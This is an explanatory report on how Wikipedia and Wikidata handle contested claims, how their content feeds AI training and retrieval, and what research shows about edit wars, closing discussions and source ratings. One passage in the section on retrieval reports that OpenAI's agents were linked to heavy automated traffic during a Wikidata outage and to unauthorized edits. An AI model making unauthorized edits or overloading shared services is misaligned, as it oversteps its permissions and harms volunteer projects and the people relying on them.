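# Curating contested knowledge for AI systems: lessons from Wikipedia and Wikidata

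## How encyclopedia content reaches language models

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that anyone can edit. When it turned 25 in January 2026, it had more than 65 million articles in over 300 languages, and readers opened them nearly 15 billion times a month, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026). Its sister project, Wikidata, is a free database. A Wikidata entry for a city gives its population, coordinates and mayor in a form that software can read directly. Volunteers maintain both projects.

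Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on encyclopedia content, and many chatbots also look up encyclopedia pages when answering questions. The way a volunteer words a disputed sentence can therefore affect the answer a chatbot gives someone who never opens the encyclopedia. This matters most for contested claims, meaning those on which reliable sources disagree or whose status as fact is disputed.

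### Who writes and who governs

Hundreds of thousands of volunteers work on Wikipedia every month, according to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025), a guide for researchers written mostly by staff of the Wikimedia Foundation. The Foundation is the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia and Wikidata and carries the legal liability. It has no day-to-day control over what articles say and steps in directly only in rare legal or safety cases. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, the Foundation's decisions take precedence over any agreement among editors, who may not undo its "office actions" without its permission.

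Each language edition of Wikipedia has its own community, which writes and enforces its own rules. Johnson and colleagues found a counterpart to the English neutrality policy in 126 editions, fewer than half of the total. They searched by page title, so some of the others may have a similar rule under another name. Most research concerns English Wikipedia, and the policies described below are from that edition.

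Wikipedia's editors are still people. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, told AFP in June 2026 that Wikipedia does not trust AI enough to let it edit articles directly. He said newer models fabricate less but the problem remains "very, very bad", as Kitson (2026) reported in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*. Wikipedia also bans editors from using language models to generate or rewrite articles, according to Data Phoenix's *Wikipedia bans LLM usage for article rewriting and generation*.

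### The rules for a disputed sentence

The central rule on content is neutral point of view, which requires editors to cover all the significant views that reliable sources have published, "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". Johnson and colleagues point out that the rule calls for an impartial summary rather than impartial content. If the sources on a subject are mostly scathing, an accurate summary of them will be scathing too. Under the rule, editors describe a dispute without trying to settle it or find a midpoint.

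In this rule, "proportionately" means that a view gets space according to its prominence in reliable sources, not its popularity among editors or the public. Wikipedians call this due weight. The article on the Earth leaves out modern flat-Earth belief, but an article about that belief can cover it at length. When reputable sources of about equal standing contradict each other, editors describe both positions. When no serious source disputes a claim, editors state it as fact, because "scientists believe that the Earth is round" would suggest doubt where there is none.

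A reliable source can be biased. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a government publication, which presents only the official view but is still good evidence of what that view is.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check material against a published reliable source. The burden of proof is on whoever adds or restores a passage. If another editor has challenged the passage, or is likely to, it needs a citation to a source that directly supports it. Even true information stays out until a reliable source has published it, and editors may agree to leave out a well-sourced detail that does not improve the article. Wikipedia's no original research policy bans facts and ideas that no reliable source has published. It also bans synthesis, which means combining published sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states.

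Editors apply these rules by consensus. They judge arguments by how well they follow policy rather than just counting votes, so one well-sourced objection can outweigh several statements of dislike. An edit that nobody disputes has consensus by default. When a discussion about an article's text ends without agreement, editors usually keep the older wording, but they usually remove contentious material about living people. Editors cannot suspend neutrality by consensus.

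An invented case shows how the rules combine. Suppose the article on a river, the Velm, contains the sentence "The Velm Dam destroyed the river's salmon", and a second editor objects. The editors have four sources:

- a 2018 review of the research in a fisheries journal, which holds the dam responsible for most of the decline
- a report from the national fisheries agency, which blames warmer water
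- a government table of fish counts
- an anonymous blog about secret chemical dumping

The editors remove the blog because it is self-published. One editor notices that the counts started to fall in the year the dam opened and wants to present this as proof that the dam caused the decline, but no source draws that conclusion, so it would be original research. They also cut "destroyed", because the river still has salmon. After some argument, the passage reads: "The number of salmon in the Velm fell by 70 percent between 1990 and 2010. A 2018 review of the research attributed most of the decline to the dam. The national fisheries agency disputes this and points to warmer water." Each sentence has a footnote. Readers can see who holds which view and where to check, although the editors have not decided what caused the decline.

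Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, points back to an earlier wording of the neutrality policy, a January 2002 draft under which no article should "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". On the Velm, that wording and the current one, which asks for proportion to sources, lead to much the same text. They lead to different text on a subject like vaccine safety, where an article written in proportion to reliable sources will plainly favor one side.

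According to McGrady (2025), in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, Wikipedia's present rule moves disputes from what is true to which sources to use and how to use them. Strangers with no shared expertise can settle those questions, but the encyclopedia takes on whatever slant its accepted sources have. McGrady notes that anyone who thinks universities, science and the mainstream press lean left will see the same lean in Wikipedia, which summarizes them. A developer who trains a model on Wikipedia also adopts its choice of sources.

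### Training and retrieval

To train a language model, a developer gathers an enormous body of text and has the model predict it piece by piece, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. The text includes a snapshot of Wikipedia, a copy of its content from one date. The trained model keeps the weights but not the text. It can often restate what an article said, but it has no reliable record of which article the claim came from, or whether it came from an encyclopedia at all.

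Retrieval happens after training, when a user asks a question, and does not change the model's weights. The chatbot searches the web, copies passages into the prompt alongside the question and builds a reply from them, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*.

The difference is large for corrections. Suppose the fisheries agency withdraws its report on the Velm in March, and an editor updates the article the same afternoon. A chatbot that fetches the live page that evening uses the new wording. Unless it retrieves the page, a model trained on a January snapshot will keep describing the dispute as ongoing until its developer retrains it on newer text. Similarly, a hoax that stands for an hour can appear in retrieved answers during that hour. It enters training data only if the developer takes the snapshot while the hoax is up, but then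 deleting it from Wikipedia doesn't change the model.

Retrieved content is also only as current as the copy it comes from. During a partial outage of Wikidata's public query service in May 2026, six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation said in October that heavy automated traffic from OpenAI's agents may have contributed to the outage. It also linked the agents to unauthorized edits, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reported, so content can also pass from models into encyclopedias. A source can also become outdated because its publisher stops maintaining it. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, found no sign that any article in Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia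 from Elon Musk's company xAI, had changed in more than three months.

Preparing the text for training also removes context. The Foundation publishes Wikipedia's full edit history and discussion pages, but developers usually take only the current text of the articles and then clean it. Meta removed hyperlinks, comments and formatting when it prepared Wikipedia for its first LLaMA model in 2023. The ready-made Wikipedia dataset that the Foundation offers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, leaves out the reference sections.

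Discussion pages have had other uses in machine learning. Google used hundreds of thousands of comments from them, which people had labelled for toxicity, to build a tool that detects abusive posts, according to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*. But when a model trains on the cleaned article about the Velm, the text includes neither the footnotes nor the argument over "destroyed". It keeps the words "the national fisheries agency disputes this" because an editor put them in the running text, where attribution survives cleaning much better than in a footnote.

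Here, saying that a model "believes" a claim means only that it reliably asserts the claim and acts on it, and implies nothing about inner experience. For example, a model believes that the dam caused most of the decline in salmon if it says so however a user phrases the question, and also favors removing the dam when asked for a plan to restore the salmon. A model does not believe the claim in this sense if it drops it when the question is rephrased, or if it merely repeats a retrieved page and returns to its earlier answer when the page is gone. Experiments have shown that changing training text can change what models assert.

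The Foundation wants American copyright law to treat the two routes differently. On October 29, 2026, it asked a federal judge in New York for permission to file a brief in the litigation between OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of publishers that includes *The New York Times*. The Foundation argued that training on copied text is probably fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without permission, but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. According to Rijo, a chatbot that retrieves from Wikipedia would then have to give credit and keep the material under the same open license. Wright (2026) reported in *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion* that the Foundation called both sides' positions "overbroad". At the start of November, the judge had not yet said whether the court would accept the brief. Credit matters particularly for contested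 claims, because a link lets readers reach the footnotes and discussion page that the chatbot's answer leaves out.

### How much AI systems use Wikipedia

Developers of early large language models gave Wikipedia far more weight than its size would suggest. According to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, English Wikipedia contained about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 0.6 percent of the text collected. OpenAI repeated it often enough that it made up 3 percent of what the model trained on. Wikipedia text from 20 language editions made up 4.5 percent of the training data for Meta's first LLaMA model. In 2023 the journalist Stephen Harrison wrote that every large language model up to then had trained on Wikipedia.

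The percentages have since shrunk as developers added more of the web. The Allen Institute for AI published the training data of its OLMo 2 models in late 2024. Wikipedia and its textbook project Wikibooks supply 3.7 billion of the about 3.9 trillion tokens in the main training stage, or roughly 0.1%. The institute used them again in a short final stage built from higher-quality text. These figures understate Wikipedia's presence because general web text includes many pages that copy or paraphrase it. Developers of the strongest commercial models do not publish a comparable breakdown.

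Some of those companies now pay for access. In January 2026 the Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers of Wikimedia Enterprise, its commercial service for heavy users, alongside Google and several smaller firms. The text is free to reuse under its license, so the customers are paying for fast and dependable delivery. Wikimedia Enterprise offers three forms of access: the latest version of a single article on request, a downloadable file of each language edition, updated hourly, and a live stream of changes. The full file suits training, and the other two suit retrieval systems that have to stay current. A system using the live stream could pick up the correction to the Velm article almost at once.

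According to the trade site TechInformed, the Foundation has not disclosed prices or terms, or said whether paid access will reduce the load from automated scraping. Bots accounted for at least 65 percent of the Foundation's most resource-consuming traffic in 2025. Page views fell by about 8 percent over the year to January 2026, which probably means fewer people notice and fix mistakes.

Retrieval is visible when a chatbot cites its sources, and several marketing firms count these citations. In *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, Law (2026) used data from Ahrefs, a company that sells such counts, and found 24,914,778 citations of Wikipedia in AI answers and 356,200 of Grokipedia, a ratio of about 70 to 1. Law estimated that the ratio for visits from search engines was 1,615 to 1, so AI systems drew on Grokipedia much more than expected from its human readership. Most of Wikipedia's citations came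 from Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews, while Grokipedia's came mainly from ChatGPT and AI Mode.

Without a total, the count of twenty-five million does not establish that Wikipedia is dominant. Limy's *Is Wikipedia a major source for LLMs?* (2026) gives a total for a different sample, in which 29.6 million of 7.6 billion citations across 977 accounts, or 0.39 percent, went to Wikipedia. The monthly share fell from 1.46 percent in August 2025 to 0.22 percent in July 2026, with much of the drop in a single step between March and April. A step that abrupt may reflect a change in how one provider cites, or in Limy's sample, more than a general turn away from Wikipedia.

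Other counts are far higher. In October 2025 Wikipedia was the most cited site in Google's AI Mode, with 12.02 percent of citations, according to PPC Land's *xAI launches Grokipedia with 885,279 articles as Wikipedia alternative* (2025). In June 2026 Ahrefs ranked it eighth among the sites that xAI's chatbot Grok cites, with 3.4 percent of citations to the top sources. These shares are hard to compare because the firms looked at different products and questions and divided by different totals. Limy's accounts probably lean toward commercial queries, which an encyclopedia does little to answer. All of the counts also exclude content that reaches models through training, because a chatbot that answers a question about the Velm from its weights has no page to cite.

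## How English Wikipedia settles editing disputes

In the invented case of the river Velm, the editors argued for a while and then agreed on wording. Suppose a few months later an editor called Ana adds a sentence to the top of the article: "The Velm Dam caused most of the decline in salmon." Another editor, Ben, deletes it because the national fisheries agency disputes the claim and the article already explains further down who holds which view.

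Ben's edit is a revert, meaning it undoes another editor's change. So far nobody has broken a rule. Wikipedia encourages editors to make changes without asking first and allows others to undo them. Editors call the recommended sequence "bold, revert, discuss", so Ana should next open a conversation on the article's discussion page.

### From a revert to a ruling

Instead, Ana puts the sentence back, Ben removes it again, and they have an edit war. Being right is no defense under Wikipedia's edit warring policy. The policy also includes the three-revert rule, which prohibits an editor from making more than three reverts on a single page within 24 hours. Undoing only part of an edit counts as a revert, even if the editor undoes a different passage each time. Reverts from all of a person's accounts are counted together.

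Ana's original sentence was an addition, not a revert, so she and Ben could each revert three times that day without breaking the rule. But administrators, the volunteers who can block accounts and lock pages, may still block someone for a slower edit war, and they usually treat a fourth revert just after the 24 hours as a violation. A first block typically lasts a day. The policy exempts some reverts, including the removal of obvious vandalism, copyright violations and badly sourced contentious claims about living people. Ben can't use the vandalism exemption, because a slanted edit made in good faith is not vandalism.

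Editors introduced the three-revert rule in 2004, and it cut reverts roughly in half, according to a research review by Ren and colleagues (2023). On some subjects, such as Israel and Palestine, the limit is one revert a day.

Someone has to report an edit war, because software does not catch violations automatically, and an administrator who is not part of the dispute has to review it. The administrator may warn or block one or both editors, or may protect the page, which stops some or all editors from changing it for a time. Protection stops the edit war without deciding who is right. It usually preserves whichever version was live at the time, so a developer's snapshot from that day would contain that version.

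On the discussion page, Ana argues that a review of the research outweighs the agency that licensed the dam. Ben argues that the agency is a reliable source and that Wikipedia shouldn't assert what a reliable source denies. Since only two people are involved, they can ask an outsider for a third opinion. They can also go to the dispute resolution noticeboard, where a volunteer tries to mediate. Of the 2,520 cases that De Kock and Vlachos (2021) counted there up to mid-2020, 237 ended in success, 149 ended in failure, and the other 2,134 closed without a result.

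The main formal way to settle a dispute is a request for comment, a public discussion where editors invite uninvolved colleagues to help. Ana asks, in a short and neutral post, whether the opening should state as fact that the dam caused most of the decline. A bot notifies other editors and removes the notice after 30 days. Suppose ten editors reply, six in favor and four against.

Any experienced editor who took no part in the discussion can now close it by reading it, deciding what the participants agreed on and writing a summary. Wikipedia's closing discussions page sets the standard at "rough consensus" and tells closers to set aside their own opinion of the question. Wikipedia's essay on closing discussions, a fuller guide, says that the number of editors on each side matters somewhat, but that closers should disregard arguments that misread or ignore policy.

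Three of the six editors on Ana's side wrote only that everyone knows dams kill fish, so the closer sets those comments aside. The other three cite the 2018 review. All four opponents cite the neutrality policy, and two of them point out that the review itself calls its estimate uncertain. The closer finds a rough consensus against the sentence, although most participants supported it. Another closer might have found no consensus, which would also have left the sentence out because the article would have kept its older wording. If Ana keeps adding the sentence after the discussion closes, an administrator can treat it as a behavior problem.

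The Arbitration Committee, the last resort for disputes that nobody else can end, also rules only on behavior and does not decide what an article should say. Jimmy Wales set it up in December 2003. Editors elect its members, who numbered 15 in October 2025, and its rulings are binding. It can ban people from the site or from one subject, and it can restrict how editors work across a whole field. In 2009 it barred internet addresses belonging to the Church of Scientology from editing, a ban it lifted in 2022. If Ana and Ben's dispute reached the committee, it would examine how they had treated each other and their sources, but it would not settle their disagreement about the salmon.

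English Wikipedia has no standing body that rules on content. The nearest equivalent is the volunteer who closes a request for comment. That person decides only the question at hand, and a different volunteer may close the next request.

### Measuring an edit war

An article's public edit history makes reverts easy to find by computer. Researchers calculate a short digital fingerprint for each saved version. When two fingerprints match, the later editor has restored the earlier text and undone the edits in between.

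Counting reverts is a poor way to find conflict, however, because editors also revert vandals. In the sample that Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues examined by hand for *Edit wars in Wikipedia* (2011), the peaceful article on Benjamin Franklin had more reverts than the bitterly disputed "Israel and the apartheid analogy". They therefore looked only at mutual reverts, where two editors have each reverted the other, and gave more weight to those between experienced editors. Vandals seldom last long enough to make many edits, while repeated mutual reverts between two veterans usually indicate serious conflict, according to *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (2014).

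Their controversy score, M, is:

M = E × Σ min(Nᵈ, Nʳ)

For each pair of editors who have reverted each other, Nᵈ and Nʳ are the numbers of edits to the article by the reverted and the reverting editor. The pair's weight is the smaller of the two numbers. The sum (Σ) runs over all such pairs except the one with the greatest weight, which Sumi and colleagues leave out so that a feud between two people does not count. E is the number of editors who have taken part in mutual reverts.

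Suppose the fight over the Velm has grown. Ana has made 120 edits to the article, Ben 80, Chen 30 and Dora 10. Ben also reverted a vandal who had made one edit, but that pair does not count because the vandal never reverted Ben.

| Pair | Edits by each | Weight | In the sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 120 and 80 | 80 | No, greatest weight |
| Ana and Chen | 120 and 30 | 30 | Yes |
| Ben and Dora | 80 and 10 | 10 | Yes |

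Four editors took part, so M = 4 × (30 + 10) = 160. When only Ana and Ben were fighting, M was zero. If a fifth editor with 400 edits now trades reverts with Ana, their pair has a weight of 120, so the formula leaves out that pair instead of Ana and Ben's. M then rises to 5 × (80 + 30 + 10) = 600.

To interpret these scores, Sumi and colleagues drew random samples of 30 articles at different scores and judged by hand whether each was controversial. They called 14 of the 30 controversial at a score of 100 and 15 at 180, so the Velm's score of 160 implies about an even chance of controversy. The count was 18 at 1,000, the threshold they adopted, and 29 at 5,600. They also checked the 30 highest-scoring articles in each of five language editions and found that 95 percent were controversial, compared with 89 percent when they ranked articles by the number of "disputed" tags editors had placed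 and 61 percent when they ranked by the number of edits. The tags did slightly better than the score on English Wikipedia alone, but worked less well in Hungarian and Persian.

Serious conflict is rare. In *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia*, Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues (2012) applied the score to a January 2010 copy of English Wikipedia with 3.2 million articles. About 12,000 articles, less than half of one percent, scored above 1,000. Fewer than 100 scored above a million, including the article on anarchism, which scored above ten million.

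A few editors often do most of the fighting within an article. For many articles, the five most combative pairs of editors accounted for more than half of the score over long periods. The exceptions were articles where new editors kept arriving to replace those who had left. Yasseri and colleagues sorted the articles with scores above 1,000 by how their scores grew. Articles in one group had a single war, after which the score flattened out and editors had evidently reached a settlement. A much smaller group went through repeated rounds of war and peace. In a sample of 44 articles on settled factual subjects, a new round began about every 1,300 edits. The remaining articles never had a lasting peace, and they included nearly all articles with scores above a million.

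A developer could easily compute the score for every article in a training set, in any language, because it needs only the public edit history. A high score would be a sign that an article's wording may depend on the date of the snapshot, but it would not identify the disputed sentence. Because the score almost never goes down, an article that has been quiet for ten years can still have a high score. The score's growth rate is a better guide to a current dispute.

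### Requests that nobody closes

An editor closed the discussion in the Velm case, but often nobody does. Jane Im, Amy Zhang and colleagues studied this problem in *Deliberation and Resolution on Wikipedia* (2018), using 7,316 requests for comment from English Wikipedia dated 2011 to 2017. They also interviewed ten of the editors who closed requests most often. Im (2018) released the dataset of requests as *rfc.sql*.

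About 57 percent of the disputes ended with a formal closing statement, according to MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*. About a tenth ended informally because the participants clearly agreed. The remaining third went stale, meaning the notice expired before anyone settled the question.

Some of these requests began with a vague or loaded question. Others became long quarrels that no outsider wanted to read, or covered subjects too obscure to attract many outsiders. Zhang told MIT News that there is a shortage of people willing to close discussions, "especially difficult, longer, and more consequential ones". This shortage is bad for contested claims because impartial readers are least likely to settle the disputes where they are most needed.

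The team trained a model to predict which requests would go stale, and it was right about 75 percent of the time. It was nearly as accurate within a week of the opening post, early enough to recruit more participants. The length of the discussion and its participants' experience were among the more useful signals. The researchers also worked on Wikum, a tool that lets people summarize a long discussion piece by piece. Early trials were encouraging, according to WikiConference's *Supporting deliberation and resolution on Wikipedia* (2019), but they involved only eight people, all frequent closers.

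When a request goes stale, the older wording usually stays, so whoever wrote it wins by default. If Ana's sentence had been in the article for five years and Ben had asked to remove it, the lack of a response would have favored Ana.

The early steps of the procedure need very few people. One editor can revert another's change, and two can discuss it. Enforcing the three-revert rule takes someone to report the violation and an administrator to act on it. A request for comment needs several outsiders interested in the topic, plus a closer willing to read the whole discussion and handle complaints afterward. Arbitration needs a community big enough to fill a committee year after year. In 2023, only eleven of Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions had one. English Wikipedia has about 291,000 active editors, according to Quillette's *AI and the Wiki Wars*, but even there closers are scarce.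 Anyone who copied this procedure for a dataset would probably have to pay people to close discussions.

Customs also differ between language editions. Yasseri and colleagues found that Hungarian editors mostly fought in the article itself and left the discussion page nearly empty. On English Wikipedia, long discussion pages tend to go with high controversy scores, but the researchers saw no sign that discussion calmed the conflict.

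### Mixed teams and political slant

Conflict may still produce better articles. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) tested this on about 230,000 English Wikipedia articles about politics, social issues and science, as they stood in December 2016. They estimated each editor's politics by comparing how much text the editor had added to articles about American conservatism and to articles about American liberalism. Scores ran from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), and editors who had written little on either subject scored near zero. They measured the polarization of an article's team of editors as the variance of the editors' scores, which is high when a team has strong partisans on both sides.

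The quality ratings came from a Wikimedia Foundation program that assigns articles to six grades, from "stub" to "featured article". The program matched the human grade exactly 63 percent of the time and came within one grade 91 percent of the time.

Shi and colleagues found that more polarized teams had better articles on politics, social issues and science, after controlling for article length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. A one-unit rise in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 19 for politics and by about 2 for both social issues and science.

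The figure of 19 makes the effect sound larger than it is, because it applies to a full unit of polarization, the difference between a team whose members all have the same score and a team split evenly between the two extremes. Across all editors of political articles, the variance was only 0.04. If the unit is the plain variance, as the paper's text implies, a team that is more polarized by 0.1 has odds about a third higher on political articles and about 7 percent higher on the other two subjects, which is still a useful gain.

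The discussion pages suggest how it might work. The most polarized third of teams covered a slightly narrower range of subjects than the least polarized third, but their vocabulary was 23 percent more diverse. The most polarized teams also argued at greater length, with less abuse, and cited the policies on neutrality and original research more often. The balance between the sides seems to matter. In the study's survey, editors said that conflicts between a lone dissenter and a like-minded group were more bitter and often ended in bans. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) reports that editors on Serbian Wikipedia have also described political division in their community as a strength.

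Shi and colleagues caution that editors chose their own teams, so people who are willing to work with opponents may simply be better editors. The measure of editors' politics is also rough. The researchers invited 500 editors to the survey and 118 answered. When they checked the measure against the self-reported party of 28 Americans, the correlation was 0.35. The grades also reflect how complete and well built an article is, and a well-built article can still be slanted.

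In *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012), Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu measured slant in about 28,000 articles on American politics by looking for phrases that members of Congress from one party used more than members from the other. In the early years the articles leaned Democratic on average, and the lean shrank over Wikipedia's first decade. Most of that change came from new articles that leaned the other way, rather than from editors correcting older articles, which typically kept much of their original slant. Johnson and colleagues also attribute the improvement mainly to new articles filling gaps.

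Enough revision does appear to reduce bias. In *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (2018), Greenstein and Zhu later compared Wikipedia with *Encyclopædia Britannica* on the same political topics. Wikipedia's articles leaned further toward Democratic phrasing and were more biased overall, but the difference in bias was smaller for articles that had been revised more often. Wikipedia's articles were also longer, so the two encyclopedias hardly differed in bias per word.

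The two results are consistent if most articles never get enough attention. In Shi and colleagues' data, political articles averaged around 165 edits, but a few famous ones had thousands and a great many had hardly any. Language models therefore train both on articles like the one on abortion, where readers probably benefit from having many editors, and on articles about people like state senators, which may give only one person's view.

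Greenstein and Zhu's measure sets its zero point midway between the parties in Congress, whereas due weight requires an article to follow its reliable sources, whichever way they lean. The measure works well for tracking change over time, but less well for judging whether an article breaks the neutrality rule.

### Whether persistence wins

An April 2026 Quillette article argues that this procedure gives power to the people with the most time, that editors usually settle disputes by majority vote, and that activists can easily round up enough voters. It adds that Democratic editors outnumber Republicans by about three to one. Sanger, in *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, objects instead that closers pick a winning view when they should look for a fair account of all the views.

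Quillette is wrong about the rules on voting. Closers are supposed to do what the closer did in the Velm case, where the minority prevailed. But many disputes never reach a closer, and numbers and stamina may well decide those. After reading discussion pages and mapping who replied to whom, Yasseri and colleagues wrote that "debates rarely conclude on the basis of merit" and that most ended through outside intervention, exhaustion or the obvious numerical superiority of one side. This was an impression from reading, not a count, and it predates most of the requests for comment that Im and colleagues studied. It is consistent, though, with the fact that a third of requests go stale.

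Later research supports this. O'Connor and colleagues (2023) analyzed 5,414 editor profiles on contentious topics and found that the camps whose views survived were more likely than the losing camps to revert, cite policy, get opponents banned and take part in arbitration. The winners also had particular control over which references stayed in. Veteran editors also dominate debates over whether to delete articles. Mayfield and Black (2019) found that 1,218 of the more than 160,000 participants in these debates had written over half of the comments.

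None of this proves that the winners were wrong. Someone who cites policy often and wins often may just know the policy and have better sources. Most of the evidence here shows who prevails, but determining whether they deserved to would require an independent judgment of the disputed claims.

Arbitration is the step with the best evidence of fairness. David Hoffman and Salil Mehra, in *Wikitruth Through Wikiorder* (2009), coded more than 250 of the committee's decisions. They found that the committee ignored the content of disputes and that its penalties closely followed the kind of misconduct it had found. Piotr Konieczny (2017) found that nationality, experience and similar factors had little influence on its decisions, but shortage of time had a lot. However, Florian Grisel (2023), in *Canceling Disputes*, argued that editors with more social capital (standing and connections in the community)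 come out of arbitration better. These findings can all be true if penalties follow strictly from the misconduct on record, but well-connected editors are better at keeping misconduct off the record or getting others to speak up for them.

Even a perfectly fair committee would answer only part of the objection, because it has no power to rule that an article is slanted. A patient, polite group can outlast everyone else on an article without ever breaking a conduct rule.

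Wikipedia's defenders reply that its editing at least happens in public. Yasseri (2025), in *Grokipedia*, grants that volunteers select themselves and bring their biases, but argues that edit histories and discussion pages make the bias visible and correctable. Quillette concedes part of this, noting that Wikipedia vets sources publicly while Grokipedia's vetting is largely opaque.

The best test of that reply is the dispute over the history of Jews in Poland. In 2023 the historians Jan Grabowski and Shira Klein published an essay arguing that a small group of committed editors had been promoting a distorted version of that history on English Wikipedia. They could trace who had written what because the record was public. The Arbitration Committee opened a case in March 2023, banned three editors from the subject and tightened the limits on which sources editors could use there. It also confirmed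 that misrepresenting sources is a matter of conduct, so it does have some authority over content. The public record made this intervention possible, but only after two outside specialists had gone through it, and few subjects on Wikipedia will ever get that kind of attention.

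## Wikipedia's ratings of news and reference sources

Editors can use limits on sources, like those the committee tightened in the Polish case, to end arguments they could never settle on the facts. Suppose Ana returns to the Velm article with a tabloid story that the dam's owner hid reports of dead fish. Ben can't find out what the owner hid, but he can ask whether the tabloid is good enough to cite. If other editors agree that it isn't, they leave the story out, whether or not it's true, until a better source reports it.

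McGrady explains that editors are supposed to judge a source by its independence from the subject and its reputation for fact-checking, corrections and editorial oversight. A source's politics should not matter in themselves.

Wikipedia editors kept arguing about the reliability of the same publications, so in 2018 they began to collect the outcomes on one page, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, usually called the perennial sources list. An editor can link to it instead of explaining again why editors shouldn't cite InfoWars, a site known for conspiracy theories.

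### How a source gets its rating

The list has five main ratings.

| Rating | What it means for an editor |
|---|---|
| Generally reliable | The source can normally support facts within its area of expertise |
| No consensus | Editors disagreed, or agreed that it depends, so each use needs its own judgment |
| Generally unreliable | Editors should normally avoid it, and never use it for information about a living person |
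| Deprecated | Editors have generally prohibited it, and a warning may appear when someone tries to cite it |
| Blacklisted | The software rejects any edit that adds a link to the site, apart from approved exceptions |

An editor can dismiss the warning about a deprecated source and save the citation. Editors can still cite a deprecated source for uncontroversial facts about that source. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, blacklisting is a separate mechanism, which editors use mostly against sites that people have spammed across Wikipedia.

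Ratings come from discussions on a public noticeboard. A source can join the list after two significant discussions or one uninterrupted request for comment, and a noticeboard discussion can count as significant even if only two editors comment on the source. Deprecation always requires a request for comment. The list only summarizes these discussions, and editors who update it are not allowed to add arguments that nobody made in them. Each entry links to the discussions so that others can check the summary. A source's absence from the list means only that editors have not argued about it repeatedly, and the source may be excellent, terrible or obscure.

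Many ratings apply to only part of what a publisher produces. Editors trust *Forbes* articles by staff but not those by outside contributors, and they trust *HuffPost* on subjects other than politics, as Johnson and colleagues note. The technology site CNET has separate ratings for three periods. Editors rate it generally reliable before October 2020, when a new owner took over, and generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-filled articles written by AI. They reached no consensus on the two years in between.

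An editor can reopen a rating by starting a discussion that presents new evidence or arguments, or points to a change in circumstances. Only a new request for comment can overturn an earlier one, unless the earlier one is clearly out of date. Editors may treat repeated attempts to reopen a recent decision as disruptive. The list marks a source as "stale" when nobody has discussed it on the noticeboard for four calendar years, but the rating normally stays in force.

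Two cases show that ratings can change. In 2019 editors deprecated a batch of sources linked to Russian disinformation in Ukraine and blacklisted the television channel 112 Ukraine along with them. Someone later pointed out that the discussion had not specifically covered 112 Ukraine. In a new discussion in 2020, editors rated the channel generally unreliable but found no consensus to deprecate or blacklist it, and they reversed the blacklisting. Editors have lowered Fox News's rating in stages. They called it biased but generally reliable in 2010, withdrew that rating for politics and science in 2020, and by June 2024 rated it generally unreliable on those two subjects.

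### The *Daily Mail* and the Anti-Defamation League

Editors had argued about the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, since at least early 2015. In January 2017, they held a request for comment on whether Wikipedia should keep using it. The Wikipedian's *What's the Truth, What's the Use?* quotes one supporter of a ban, who accused the paper of inventing quotes and doctoring pictures. Some people wanted to keep the *Mail* for routine matters such as sports scores, but the same editor replied that if something really happened, another source would have it too.

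Opponents of the ban argued that the Daily Mail was reliable on some subjects, that it may have been more reliable in the past, and that it was wrong to single out one bad source among many. BetaNews' *Wikipedia bans use of Daily Mail as a source* gives the closers' replies. They accepted that editors might sometimes need to cite an old issue, or to cite the paper in an article about it, but expected this to be rare. They wrote that the complaint about singling it out was outside the question, and that editors were free to discuss other sources later.

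The closers' ruling, which The Journal printed, declared use of the *Daily Mail* "generally prohibited, especially when other more reliable sources exist". Editors could no longer cite its coverage to show that a subject deserves an article, and the closers asked for a filter to warn anyone who tried to cite it. Newspapers called this a ban, but some editors objected to the word, according to *The Daily Mail does not run Wikipedia* (TeeVeeed, Milowent and Forsyth, 2017).

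According to Press Gazette, *The Times* argued that the decision reflected "less a concern for accuracy than dislike of the Daily Mail's opinions". The supporters' examples were about accuracy, which counts against that reading. But even a long list of bad stories doesn't show whether a paper gets things wrong more often than its rivals, and a paper's political opponents have the most reason to compile one.

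The decision on the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, was narrower. In May 2024 the list still rated the ADL generally reliable, including on hate groups and extremism in the United States, although editors who used its labels were supposed to attribute them to the ADL. By then a new discussion had begun, and 120 editors took part over two months.

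Critics pointed out that the ADL had changed its method so that it counted pro-Palestinian protests as antisemitic incidents. They also objected to the definition of antisemitism it used, which they considered too broad. Other editors defended the ADL in every context. The closers split the question into three parts:

- On the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, including claims that pro-Palestinian activists are antisemitic, the ADL became generally unreliable.
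- On antisemitism unconnected with Israel or Zionism, it remained roughly reliable.
- Its database of hate symbols remained reliable for the existence of a symbol and simple facts about it, but not for details such as a symbol's history.

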